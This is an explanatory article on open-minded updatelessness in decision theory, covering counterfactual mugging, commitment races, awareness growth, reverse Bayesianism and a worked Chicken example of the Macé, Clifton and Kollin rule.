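# Open-minded updatelessness: committing to policies while the prior can still be revised

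## Choosing a policy from a prior, and the cost of fixing the prior too early

Open-minded updatelessness is a family of proposals in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. The proposals build on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan using the beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence, then follows that plan whatever happens. The open-minded versions let the agent revise those starting beliefs if they left something out or if it comes to think that it set them badly. Most of this work is informal and appears on web forums such as LessWrong. Many of the writers have future AI systems in mind, since a program can bind itself in ways that people cannot, but the puzzle arises for any agent whose behaviour others can foresee.

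### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A being that reliably foretells what people would do tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $1,000, but only if it foresees that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. (Nesov's own version has a $10,000 reward, and the request comes on tails. The smaller sum is enough to make the point.)

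Suppose the agent can bind itself before the toss. Binding itself to pay is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

while refusing is worth nothing, so it binds itself. Now suppose that nobody offered it the chance, and the coin has already landed heads. The $1,000 belonged to a toss that went the other way. Handing over $100 gains the agent nothing now, and there is no second round in which it might. An agent that reasons from what it now knows keeps its money, and an agent of that kind would also have received nothing on tails.

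Some terms are needed here. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make, and "pay if asked" is part of one. The *prior* is the set of probabilities by which the agent evaluates policies before it takes any evidence into account, in this case one half for each side of the coin. The being is a *predictor*, another party that foresees the agent's policy and acts on the forecast. An *updateful* agent conditions on what it observes and then picks the best action by the resulting probabilities. An *updateless* agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, even after observations that make an action look costly. In symbols, with U for utility and E for expected value:

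- updateful: having observed o, take the action a with the highest E[U | a, o];
- updateless: find the policy π with the highest E[U | π], and do whatever π prescribes for o.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed the first theory of the second kind. That early version chose actions one at a time, and *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, gives an example of why this was a mistake. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other result. An agent that picks each action separately may take the $10 if it expects that it would have done so on the other result, whereas an agent that picks a whole policy takes the $20 on both results.

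The updateful agent in Nesov's example would like to commit to paying, but it does not pay when the time comes. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never strictly prefers to commit in advance to something other than what it would choose on the spot. Agents that follow either of the two best-known decision theories are not dynamically consistent. Causal decision theory weighs only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory weighs what the act is evidence for, but under both theories the agent keeps the $100 once the coin has landed heads.

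An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red and is scored on accuracy. The best policy is to answer with the share of red among the remaining balls, which is one half at first, then four ninths if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates would give the same answers. The updateless agent reaches them without revising a probability, because its policy already pairs each history of draws with an answer. The two kinds of agent behave differently when what the agent would do after one observation affects what it receives after another, as in the mugging.

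*Time 0* is the moment from whose standpoint the agent evaluates policies. A commenter on Nesov's post asked which prior the agent is meant to use. The agent should pay if it uses its prior from before the toss, but paying only costs it money if it uses the prior it holds after learning that it lost. The instruction to be updateless therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies time 0.

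### What committing buys, and what learning buys

The $450 exists only because another party responds to the agent's policy. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the predictor is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 500q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 55%. People who know each other may well predict each other more accurately than that.

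In a more everyday example from the LessWrong entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so standard game theory counts it as irrational. But if Bob can tell that Alice would follow through, he probably won't steal, and she will rarely have to act on the threat. The policy is good by her prior, provided that Bob really is unlikely to steal from people like her.

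The opposing consideration is the value of information. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, illustrates it with someone who can check the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of rain is one half, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10, a walk with the umbrella 6 in any weather, and a soaking 0. Without the forecast, the best choice is to take the umbrella, which is worth 6, since leaving it at home is worth only 5 on average. With a free and reliable forecast, the walker takes the umbrella only on wet days and averages 8, so the forecast is worth 2.

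The general result goes by the name of I. J. Good, who gave a short proof in 1967, though Pettigrew traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. If e stands for what the agent might learn,

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[U(a) | e].

The left side is the value of choosing after looking, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Free information never lowers expected utility, and raises it whenever the information might change the choice.

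Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the proof assumes that looking doesn't affect anything the payoffs depend on, and that the agent is sure it will update properly and choose well afterwards. Skyrms also uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that the result fails for evidential decision theory. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a forecaster predicted that the agent would take only that box, and a transparent box holds $1,000. The agent may peek into the opaque box for free before choosing. An evidential agent declines because it knows that after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds cases where the result also fails for causal decision theory. In one of them, a predictor fills two boxes according to whether the agent will glance out of the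 window to check for rain, and the glance cuts the agent's expected payoff from $1 to 50 cents.

Peeking is less risky for an updateless agent, because it can keep to the policy of taking one box whatever it sees. It can also still use the forecast in the umbrella case, since "check, and carry the umbrella if the forecast is rain" is itself a policy, and the best one under the walker's prior. If the prior covered every possibility with sensible probabilities, and the agent could work out the best policy, there would be little reason to choose any other way, but real agents have no such prior.

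### How a fixed prior goes wrong

A policy can fail because the prior it was chosen from is confident and mistaken. Suppose the mugger's coin lands heads 95% of the time, but the agent's prior is certain that the coin is fair. The agent's policy of paying then loses an average of $45 a round (0.95 × $100 less 0.05 × $1,000). Even a lopsided record of earlier tosses doesn't help, because an agent certain that the coin is fair will attribute any record to luck. If the prior had assigned some probability to a biased coin, the best policy could have included a clause to stop paying after enough heads.

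A prior can also leave a possibility out. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented a second being, "No-mega", that rewards exactly those agents who would have *refused* the mugger. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and the mugger otherwise, and No-mega also gives $1,000. A policy of paying the mugger is worth 450(1 − p) dollars and one of refusing is worth 1,000p dollars, so paying is right only while p is below about 31%. At p = ½, refusing is worth $500 and paying $225. An agent that has never thought of No-mega has no value for p, not even a low one, and it keeps paying.

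An agent that has thought of both beings must still choose p, and it may choose on poor grounds. The principle of indifference gives each hypothesis on the list the same probability, so p is one half and the agent should refuse. If the agent instead considers how beings of each kind might come to exist, and arrives at 5%, it should pay. The observations and the list of hypotheses are the same in both cases, and only the principle for assigning probabilities differs. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, point out that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary or come from principles that the agent would reject on reflection.

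### Commitment races

Agents could think until they have a decent prior and only then commit, but *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why they may not wait. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, provided that the other sees it and can still steer. Kokotajlo claims that agents who choose purely by expected consequences generally face the same situation, because they give in to credible threats and threaten anyone who will give in. Whoever commits first therefore shapes what the rest do, so each agent has a reason to commit before the others.

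Committing "first" here means committing while knowing less about the others' commitments, regardless of clock time. An agent can therefore fall behind just by thinking, because working out what the other driver will probably do is a way of learning about his commitments. An agent that concludes "he will never swerve" has a reason to swerve, and if the other driver can foresee that conclusion, he has a reason to become someone who never swerves. Committing at once, on whatever vague opinions the agent holds, can then look like the safest course, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash.

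This can go badly even if the agents aren't malicious. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would allot, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each finds that it has bound itself to punish the other's reasonable request. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and writes that he is glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

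People disagree about how serious the problem is. In a reply to the post, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. If someone demands $6 of a $10 pie that he thinks should be split evenly, he agrees with a probability just under 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so making it early gains nothing. Dai answered that he did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, and that others who had tried seemed to have got stuck at the same point. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes the case that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could handle the problem, but it now opens with a notice from its author reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Commitment races therefore seem to be a reasonable concern, though not a proven one.

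### Evidence, awareness and principles

A race gives an agent a reason to fix its policy while its prior is still poor. Its options for dealing with this later depend on which of three kinds of change have happened since time 0.

The first is *evidence*, an observation, such as the coin landing heads, that favours some possibilities already in the prior over others. The updateless agent declines to condition on evidence, and gains the $450 by doing so.

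*Awareness growth* is coming to conceive of a possibility one hadn't conceived of before. Macé and colleagues call the set of propositions that an agent has conceived of, whether or not it believes them, its *awareness state*. When No-mega first occurs to the agent, its awareness state grows. The agent can't use ordinary conditioning to handle this, because its old prior didn't assign No-mega any probability that conditioning could raise or lower. It needs a new prior over a larger set of possibilities that includes No-mega.

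The third kind is a change in the agent's *principles for setting priors*. For example, the agent might replace indifference with an estimate of how often each sort of being would arise. The list stays the same, and the agent may have observed nothing new.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps its original prior and policy when its awareness grows. It stays dynamically consistent, but it cannot correct for possibilities it failed to think of at time 0, and its policy may not specify what to do in a situation it could not then have described. An *open-minded* agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, then follows the best policy still available under that prior. It still does not condition on the coin having landed heads, so if it stops paying after thinking of No-mega, it does so because paying now looks like a bad policy when judged from before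 the toss.

The distinction is clear in theory, but it is unclear whether an agent can respond to new awareness and better principles while keeping what it gained by not responding to evidence. Macé and colleagues proposed a rule for doing so in 2023, but some who have worked on the problem think the trade-off between committing and learning is unavoidable. The case of Alice and Bob shows the difficulty. Alice's threat protects her because Bob expects her to carry it out, but if she is willing to reconsider whenever she thinks of something new, Bob may be able to foresee that too.

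## Revising a prior without updating on evidence

An open-minded agent needs a procedure that takes a newly conceived proposition or a newly accepted principle and produces a new prior over everything the agent can now describe. This prior belongs to time 0, so nothing the agent has observed since then should affect it. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have worked on parts of this procedure, though nearly always for agents that go on to update in the ordinary way.

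### Why conditioning cannot do it

Suppose an agent has conceived of only two possibilities, X and Y, which exclude each other. It gives "X or Y" probability 1. If it conditions on any evidence E, it gets

P(X or Y | E) = P((X or Y) and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

If an agent's prior assigns a total probability of 1 to two possibilities, no observation can lower that total. When the agent later thinks of a third possibility, Z, that is incompatible with both, conditioning cannot give Z any probability.

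Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, say that in ordinary Bayesian learning the set of possibilities can only shrink, and they collect historical cases in which it grew. When Columbus set out for India, he could consider drowning, turning back or arriving, but not finding a new continent. They also cover possibilities that people had ruled out, such as mosquitoes carrying yellow fever. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry the disease bred in the bowls. Conditioning can't raise the probability of something an agent never thought of, or of something it gave probability zero.

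An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can set some probability aside for a *catch-all*, the proposition that the truth is something it hasn't thought of. Z can then take its probability from the catch-all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson holds that awareness growth is just an improved ability to tell possibilities apart, and rejects the common view that orthodox Bayesianism cannot accommodate it because catch-alls are defective. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that people can value even outcomes they can't yet describe, by asking how someone exactly like them but more aware would judge those outcomes. If a prospective parent thinks her more aware self is equally likely to value some unforeseen side of parenthood at 10 or at −4, and expects her probabilities to stay the same, she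 should value it at 3 now.

A catch-all makes room for Z, but an agent that gives its catch-all 10% still has to decide how much of that belongs to Z, and it may come to think that 10% was far too little.

### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule for the new probabilities is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø derive from axioms about choice. One of the axioms is that the agent ranks lotteries in the same order whatever set of acts it is considering. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a more general version. If A and B are incompatible propositions that the agent had already conceived of, P is its old prior and P⁺ its new one, then

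P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose X had probability 0.6 and Y had 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. If Z now gets probability z, X gets 0.6(1 − z) and Y gets 0.4(1 − z). With z at 0.1, they get 0.54 and 0.36, and with z at 0.5, they get 0.30 and 0.20. The ratio is still 1.5 in both cases. Conditioning either new prior on "X or Y" restores the original 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule is effectively the reverse of conditioning.

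The rule does not constrain z, which is often the number the agent most needs. For example, No-mega rewards agents who would refuse to pay the counterfactual mugger, so paying is the better policy only if No-mega's probability is below about 31%. An agent that has just thought of No-mega can therefore either pay or refuse without violating reverse Bayesianism.

The rule can also preserve ratios that should change. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines a guest in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives probability ½ to the landlord and ½ to Bob, and therefore ½ to the singer being a tenant. The guest then realizes there might be another tenant. Under the rule, "landlord" and "tenant" must stay at 1:1 because they are incompatible, and since they cover all the cases, each keeps ½. "Landlord"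 and "Bob" are also incompatible, so Bob keeps ½ too, which leaves the other tenant with probability zero. The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability of "tenant" rise.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) also limits the rule, because a new idea can affect the relative probabilities of old ones. In an invented example, an agent about to make a deal gives a probability of 0.6 to the other party keeping his word and 0.4 to his breaking it. The agent then thinks of the possibility that the other party belongs to a guild that expels cheats. It gives this a probability of 0.5, and expects guild members to keep their word 95% of the time and everyone else 60%. The probability that he keeps his word is now 0.775, and the ratio of keeping to breaking has risen from 1.5 to about 3.4. The agent has observed nothing new,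 but the change in the ratio seems quite reasonable.

Steele and Stefánsson's restricted rule fixes the ratio of A to B only if the new propositions are incompatible with both A and B, or if supposing that one of the new propositions is true would leave the ratio unchanged. This handles the guild example, and it would also let the guest give the other tenant some probability. But another example from Mahtani defeats it. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal. If Stonehenge gets 20%, heads must fall to 40%, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 50%, and only the lion should lose probability.

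The singer and coin examples have the same logical form and the same starting probabilities, but the sensible revisions are different. No rule that uses only the form and these probabilities can get both right. The agent also needs to use what it knows about tenants and coins.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

The "open-minded" in open-minded updatelessness comes from the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn. Their open-minded Bayesian starts with a short list of statistical hypotheses and adds others as people propose them. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, describe the main versions:

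- The *vocal* version includes a catch-all whose prior is a symbol instead of a number. Each new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all.
- The *silent* version drops the catch-all and works with probabilities conditional on the current list. A new hypothesis gets whatever present probability p the agent chooses, and the agent multiplies the others by 1 − p.
- The *hybrid* version works silently until someone proposes a new hypothesis. The agent then takes a prior for it out of the catch-all, as of the start of the inquiry, and runs all the past evidence through the enlarged prior.

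The hybrid version is quite close to what an open-minded updateless agent does. Both agents go back to the start and set the prior they would want for the longer list. The Bayesian then conditions that prior on everything observed so far, whereas the updateless agent looks for the best policy without conditioning.

If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, its predictions converge with probability 1 to those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that open-minded Bayesians have the same guarantee once someone proposes the true hypothesis, provided that there is a limit to how many new hypotheses will ever arrive. Without that limit, every version of the open-minded Bayesian can fail to converge.

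The silent version fails because the agent can keep giving a large share of its probability to new hypotheses that make bad predictions. In the hybrid version, new hypotheses share a limited stock of prior, but those tailored to past data can still distort the agent's predictions. Suppose the coin is fair, and after 20 tosses someone proposes a hypothesis on which exactly those 20 results were certain. The true hypothesis gave that sequence a probability of 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. A new hypothesis with a prior of one in a million therefore ends up about as probable as the true one, and it may predict anything for the next toss. If such hypotheses keep coming, the agent's predictions may never settle.

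Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by making the agent forward-looking. The agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past data the same probabilities that the agent did. Past data then don't count for or against the new hypothesis, so it enters with a posterior equal to its prior. New hypotheses must still share a limited total of prior probability. Under these two conditions, the agent's predictions of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the whole future, but they have no proof.

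An updateless agent doesn't multiply its prior by how well each hypothesis fits the data, so it doesn't face the problem in this form. But the same problem could arise less visibly if a hypothesis seems to deserve a large prior only because it fits what the agent has already seen.

### No single norm

Another approach is to take the arguments that justify conditioning on evidence and see what they imply about awareness growth. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, tried this with six such arguments and got three different norms.

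Two of the arguments compare updating plans by their expected practical or epistemic value under the prior. An agent can't do this for awareness growth, because its prior contains no probabilities for what it will think of next, and it can't consider a particular idea in advance without already having had it. These arguments therefore permit any new probabilities.

Two others require the agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of those it might adopt later. This rules out very little, because the agent can balance any bizarre revision with an equally bizarre one in the other direction.

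The remaining two arguments favour the new probabilities that look best when evaluated using the old ones. If the new idea adds a possibility outside the old list, these arguments again place no constraint on the new probabilities. If it splits an old possibility into finer ones, they require the agent to keep all of its old probabilities.

Pettigrew thinks the last requirement is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, and give probability ⅓ each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably move to ¼ for each of the four positions, since you would have started there if you had known about all four. That raises "liberal" from ⅓ to ½ and changes the ratio between "liberal" and "conservative", so the case is also a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism.

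Keeping the old probabilities can also be a mistake. Suppose you gave ⅓ each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and you keep those probabilities after realizing she might be a leftist. You will then pay £1 each for three bets, one on each of the original possibilities, that return £3 if correct. You break even if one of the three is true and lose £3 if she is a leftist.

Pettigrew concludes that all of these arguments apply to an agent only while it still stands by its prior, and that awareness growth often makes people stop doing so. Typically, they realise that if they had been aware of the new possibility from the start, they would have begun with different probabilities and would now have different beliefs. The effect is usually local. Thinking of leftists will change your view of Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos remain in the wild. Pettigrew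 offers this as a description of when people abandon their priors, and denies that there is a norm for when they should.

An open-minded updateless agent can revise its prior without being irrational. But two careful agents with the same observations and the same new idea may revise differently and end up with different policies, and these arguments don't show that either has made a mistake.

### Ur-priors and cohesive decision theory

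Philosophers call the probabilities an agent has before any evidence its *ur-priors*. An agent that relies on them goes back to them each time and conditions on everything it currently knows, instead of adjusting yesterday's probabilities. If it has forgotten something, it conditions on less, and it doesn't carry forward old mistakes in updating.

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, observes that authors understand ur-prior conditionalization in different ways, and that the different versions solve different problems. One of these problems is learning about new theories. If the ur-prior is the one the agent actually began with, a new theory is as hard to accommodate as before. If it is the one the agent would or should have begun with had it been more aware, the ur-prior changes as the agent's awareness grows. The second reading is very close to an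 open-minded prior.

An earlier paper, *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), supplies the matching theory of choice. It discusses cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into a disastrous series of choices. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended the standard theory by arguing that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only when the agent can't bind itself. Meacham suggests rejecting this defence and offers *cohesive decision theory* as an alternative. Under this theory, the agent estimates its initial probabilities, finds the plan with the highest expected utility by those probabilities, and carries out its part of the plan. The agent therefore pays the counterfactual mugger even if it never bound itself to do so.

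Cohesive decision theory is nearly the same idea as updateless decision theory. One difference is that updateless theory usually treats the agent as an algorithm, which a predictor might also be running, whereas cohesive theory does not, and comes in causal and evidential versions. Cohesive theory doesn't deal with awareness growth on its own. Combining it with an ur-prior that changes as the agent becomes more aware gives something very like open-minded updatelessness, but still leaves open what that ur-prior should be.

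### Better principles, and the prior one should have had

Macé and colleagues favour deriving the agent's prior from a set of principles that assigns a prior to any awareness state. When the awareness state grows, the agent applies the principles again. If F stands for the principles and S for the awareness state, the prior is F(S). Thinking of No-mega changes S, and giving up the principle of indifference changes F.

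Under indifference, an agent that had thought of both beings refused to pay. Suppose it then notices that muggers might use coins, dice or cards, and counts these as three hypotheses. No-mega's probability falls from ½ to ¼, which is below the 31% threshold, so the agent should pay. The agent has only described one of the beings in more detail, and has learned nothing about how common either is. It might reasonably conclude that it should not have used indifference.

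A simplicity principle gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In one version, each extra bit halves the weight. Describing No-mega requires describing the mugger and adding something. If the addition takes three bits, No-mega gets one eighth of the mugger's weight, or a probability of about 11%, so the agent should again pay. However, the result depends on the language the agent uses for its descriptions. Macé and colleagues also warn that a procedure for setting priors in every awareness state will often be computationally intractable. Their 2023 framework takes F as given and leaves changes in F to future work. They say it isn't clear whether reasonable principles exist for *logical priors*, the probabilities an agent gives to logical and mathematical claims it hasn't yet worked out.

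The agent also needs a standard for calling one principle better than another. If rationality permits exactly one prior, the standard is simple, because the agent should have had that prior. Pettigrew points out that people who believe this already have an answer to awareness growth, which is to work out the right probabilities for the longer list of possibilities. One candidate for the right prior is the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads probability as evenly as the evidence allows. The decision theorist Abram Demski also holds that there is a correct prior for an agent to learn.

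If rationality permits many priors, it doesn't by itself determine "the prior I should have had". Macé and colleagues define that prior by applying the agent's current standards to its position at time 0, and leave open how to understand "should". Pettigrew's account concerns the prior the agent *would* have assigned, but an immature agent might well have assigned a silly one.

Mahtani suggests another possibility, that people often have attitudes to propositions they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing is only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, but someone who has often stayed in a close friend's small flat is astonished. Neither had thought of the other tenant before, so the difference in surprise must come from something already in their minds. If these dispositions count as probabilities, the agent already has the seemingly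 missing part of its prior and only has to find it. However, Mahtani doesn't try to extend the account to radically new concepts, which may be where an agent needs the most help.

The agent's current standards seem the most workable of these readings, but they create a problem because the agent's experience since time 0 has shaped them.

### When one event is both evidence and a new idea

New ideas often come with evidence for them. The guest in Bob's flat may think of another tenant because the voice doesn't sound quite like Bob or the landlord. In the game of Chicken that Macé and colleagues use, one player thinks of the possibility that the other is crazy only after seeing him refuse to swerve. An open-minded agent has to add the new idea to its prior without conditioning on the evidence that came with it, because that would be updating.

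Counterfactual mugging shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the coin lands heads, and this makes the agent think of two-headed coins for the first time. Heads is also evidence for the new hypothesis, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so only half the time. If z is the prior probability that the coin has two heads, a policy of paying is worth

450(1 − z) − 100z dollars,

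which is positive as long as z is below 81.8%. Trick coins are common where this agent lives, and its principles put z at 70%. Paying is then worth $65, so it should pay. But if the agent also counts the toss as evidence, z rises to 82.4%, paying is worth about −$3, and it keeps its money. An agent with looser standards could decide that it should have been nearly certain of a two-headed coin all along. It would then refuse just as an updateful agent does, and call this a revision of its prior.

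Reverse Bayesianism doesn't apply here, because Pettigrew states the rule on the assumption that nothing relevant has happened except the growth in awareness. The definition from Macé and colleagues already excludes conditioning. If the prior depends only on the awareness state, it can't matter how the agent got the idea, so the agent could ask what prior it would have given to two-headed coins if it had read about them in a novel.

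This test works only if the principles don't use later evidence, which is difficult to ensure. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent might judge how likely a type of opponent is by thinking about the evolutionary processes that produce such opponents. That is sensible, but the agent would also have to use its time-0 probabilities for those processes, and it may have learned most of what it knows about them after time 0.

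The forward-looking Bayesian of Sterkenburg and de Heide has the most exact method, because a new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting earlier data. The limited stock of prior also limits the total probability that new hypotheses can take. But the data can still influence how much prior the agent chooses to give each one, and the method is meant for an agent that will condition on everything it observes afterwards. Mahtani treats the odd voice as a case of ordinary conditioning, using probabilities the guest already had unconsciously. An updateless agent could try to recover those probabilities without then conditioning on the voice. But Mahtani only sketches this account, and an agent that has heard the voice may not be able to tell what it thought before from what it thinks now.

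Even keeping all later evidence out of the prior would not fully solve the problem, because what an agent observes affects which ideas it has. Suppose the agent thinks of two-headed coins whenever the coin lands heads but never when it lands tails, and its principles then lead it to set z at 90%. It correctly leaves the toss out of this figure, and so refuses to pay. The being can foresee that the agent will get this idea on heads and refuse, so it pays nothing on tails, just as with an updateful agent.

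## The open-minded rule in a game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues published their rule in July 2023 and illustrated it with a version of Chicken in which one driver foresees the other's policy. The game has only a few moves, so it is easy to see how a revised prior changes what the agent does.

### The game

One driver is a predictor and the other is Alice. The predictor moves first and either swerves or dares, which means driving straight on. Alice sees its move and then makes her own. But the predictor foresees perfectly how she would answer each move, so it is responding to her policy.

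Alice's payoffs are:

- 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares;
- −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves;
- −10 if both of them dare.

If both swerve, she gets less than 0, because she has given way to someone who had already given way to her.

Two letters specify Alice's policy. The first is her action if the predictor swerves, and the second is her action if it dares. Under "dd" she always dares, and under "ds" she dares only if the predictor has swerved. A *normal* predictor makes whichever move is best for it given her policy, so it swerves if she would answer a dare with a dare, and otherwise it dares. A *crazy* predictor dares whatever her policy is.

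| Alice's policy | Normal predictor's move | Her payoff against a normal predictor | Her payoff against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd | swerves | 0 | −10 |
| ds | dares | −1 | −1 |
| sd | swerves | below 0 | −10 |
| ss | dares | −1 | −1 |

The policy sd is never better than dd, and ss always gives the same result as ds, so Alice only needs to compare dd with ds. Suppose she is aware of both types, and p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Then

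U(dd) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p,

U(ds) = (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1.

Always daring is better when p is below 1/10. If p is 2%, its expected payoff is −0.2, and Alice should accept an occasional crash because the policy makes every normal predictor swerve. If p is 30%, its expected payoff is −3, and Alice should swerve when the predictor dares.

These sums use the probability of each outcome supposing that Alice has a given policy. In evidential decision theory, this is a conditional probability. In functional decision theory, a choice is the output of an algorithm that a predictor might also be running, so the relevant probability is that of the outcome occurring if the algorithm produced that policy. Macé and colleagues allow either reading. Both give the same result here because Alice is certain how each type of predictor would respond to each policy.

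"Crazy" predictors include those that dare by mistake or because they wrongly forecast that Alice will swerve, as well as a driver who threw out the steering wheel before learning anything about her. Macé and colleagues accept that such types may be quite rare in Chicken, but they think the problem is more plausible in bargaining, where the other party may have committed because of an idea of fairness that the agent has never thought of. Kokotajlo's two AI systems were in a similar position, since each had committed to punishing a demand that was reasonable by the other's formula.

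### The closed-minded and open-minded rules

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice, so at time 0, the start of the game, her awareness state contains only the normal type. Always daring is then worth 0, the most she can get. She expects never to see a dare, but the predictor dares.

A closed-minded Alice acts as though she still hadn't thought of crazy predictors, so she dares even when she sees the predictor dare. Every normal predictor swerves for her, so she only sees dares from crazy ones, and she loses 10 each time they crash. If 30% of predictors are crazy, she loses an average of 3 a game, when she could have lost 1.

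The closed-minded rule is also undefined when an agent learns that the action it planned is impossible. For example, a novice chess player might plan to castle as soon as the opponent gives check, then discover mid-game that a king may not castle out of check. Macé and colleagues don't think this gap matters much. The agent could be open-minded in just these cases, or it could follow whichever possible policy is closest to the one it intended. The second option requires a measure of closeness, and different measures might lead to different moves.

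An agent has *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at time 0. It follows the open-minded rule, *ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness* (EA-OMU), if it also switches each time to the available policy that is best under the new prior. "Ex ante" means from the standpoint of time 0.

A policy is available if it is consistent with what the agent has already done. Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel and only then thinks of crazy predictors. She may decide that she should have kept the wheel, but policies that involve keeping it are no longer available, so she can't switch to one under EA-OMU. In the game as described, she thinks of crazy predictors before she acts, so every policy is still available.

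The condition concerns the agent's own actions, not its observations. Once the predictor has dared, Alice can't get the outcome in which it swerves. But if she therefore dismissed the policy of always daring, she would be updating on the dare. She has to keep treating the policy as available and count in its favour all the normal predictors that would have swerved.

### Alice's three histories

If Alice had been aware of everything from the start, she would have two possible histories when her turn came, one for each of the predictor's moves. When awareness can grow, a history must also include what she is aware of. Macé and colleagues assume that seeing a dare makes Alice think of the crazy type, and they distinguish three histories:

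- h₁: the predictor has swerved, and Alice is aware only of the normal type;
- h₂: the predictor has dared, and Alice is aware only of the normal type;
- h₃: the predictor has dared, and Alice is aware of both types.

Alice never reaches h₂, because a dare always gives her the new idea. It is on the list because she imagines it at time 0 when she considers what she would do after a dare. Her original policy, dd, covers h₁ and h₂ but not h₃, which she can't describe yet. A closed-minded Alice treats h₃ as if it were h₂.

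A full policy now has three letters, one for each history. Under "ddd" Alice dares at all three, and under "dds" she dares at h₁ and h₂ but swerves at h₃. Both policies start with "dd" because daring was best in her original awareness state, so she only has to decide what to do at h₃. Let p₃ be the prior probability of the crazy type that she adopts there. By the same arithmetic as before,

U(ddd) = −10p₃,

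U(dds) = −1.

If p₃ is above 1/10, the EA-OMU policy is dds, and Alice swerves. If p₃ is below 1/10, the EA-OMU policy is ddd, and she does what a closed-minded Alice would do.

The predictor is aware of both types throughout and foresees what Alice would do at each history. If a normal predictor foresees ddd, it swerves, and she never thinks of the crazy type. If it foresees dds, it dares, because it knows that the dare will make her think of the crazy type and that she will then swerve. It must therefore foresee how she will assign a probability to a hypothesis she hasn't yet conceived of, so her principles for setting priors can affect how it treats her before she has reason to use them.

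### How the revised prior settles her choice

Suppose first that Alice uses the principle of indifference. She gives each type a probability of ½, which makes ddd worth −5 and dds worth −1, so she swerves.

Macé and colleagues call this example unrealistic and prefer an estimate based on how some predictors might have evolved a preference for crashing. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks the predictor has a 10% chance of coming from an environment that favours this preference, and that a quarter of the predictors from such an environment have it and no others do. Then p₃ is 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%. The policy ddd is worth −0.25, which is better than −1, so she dares.

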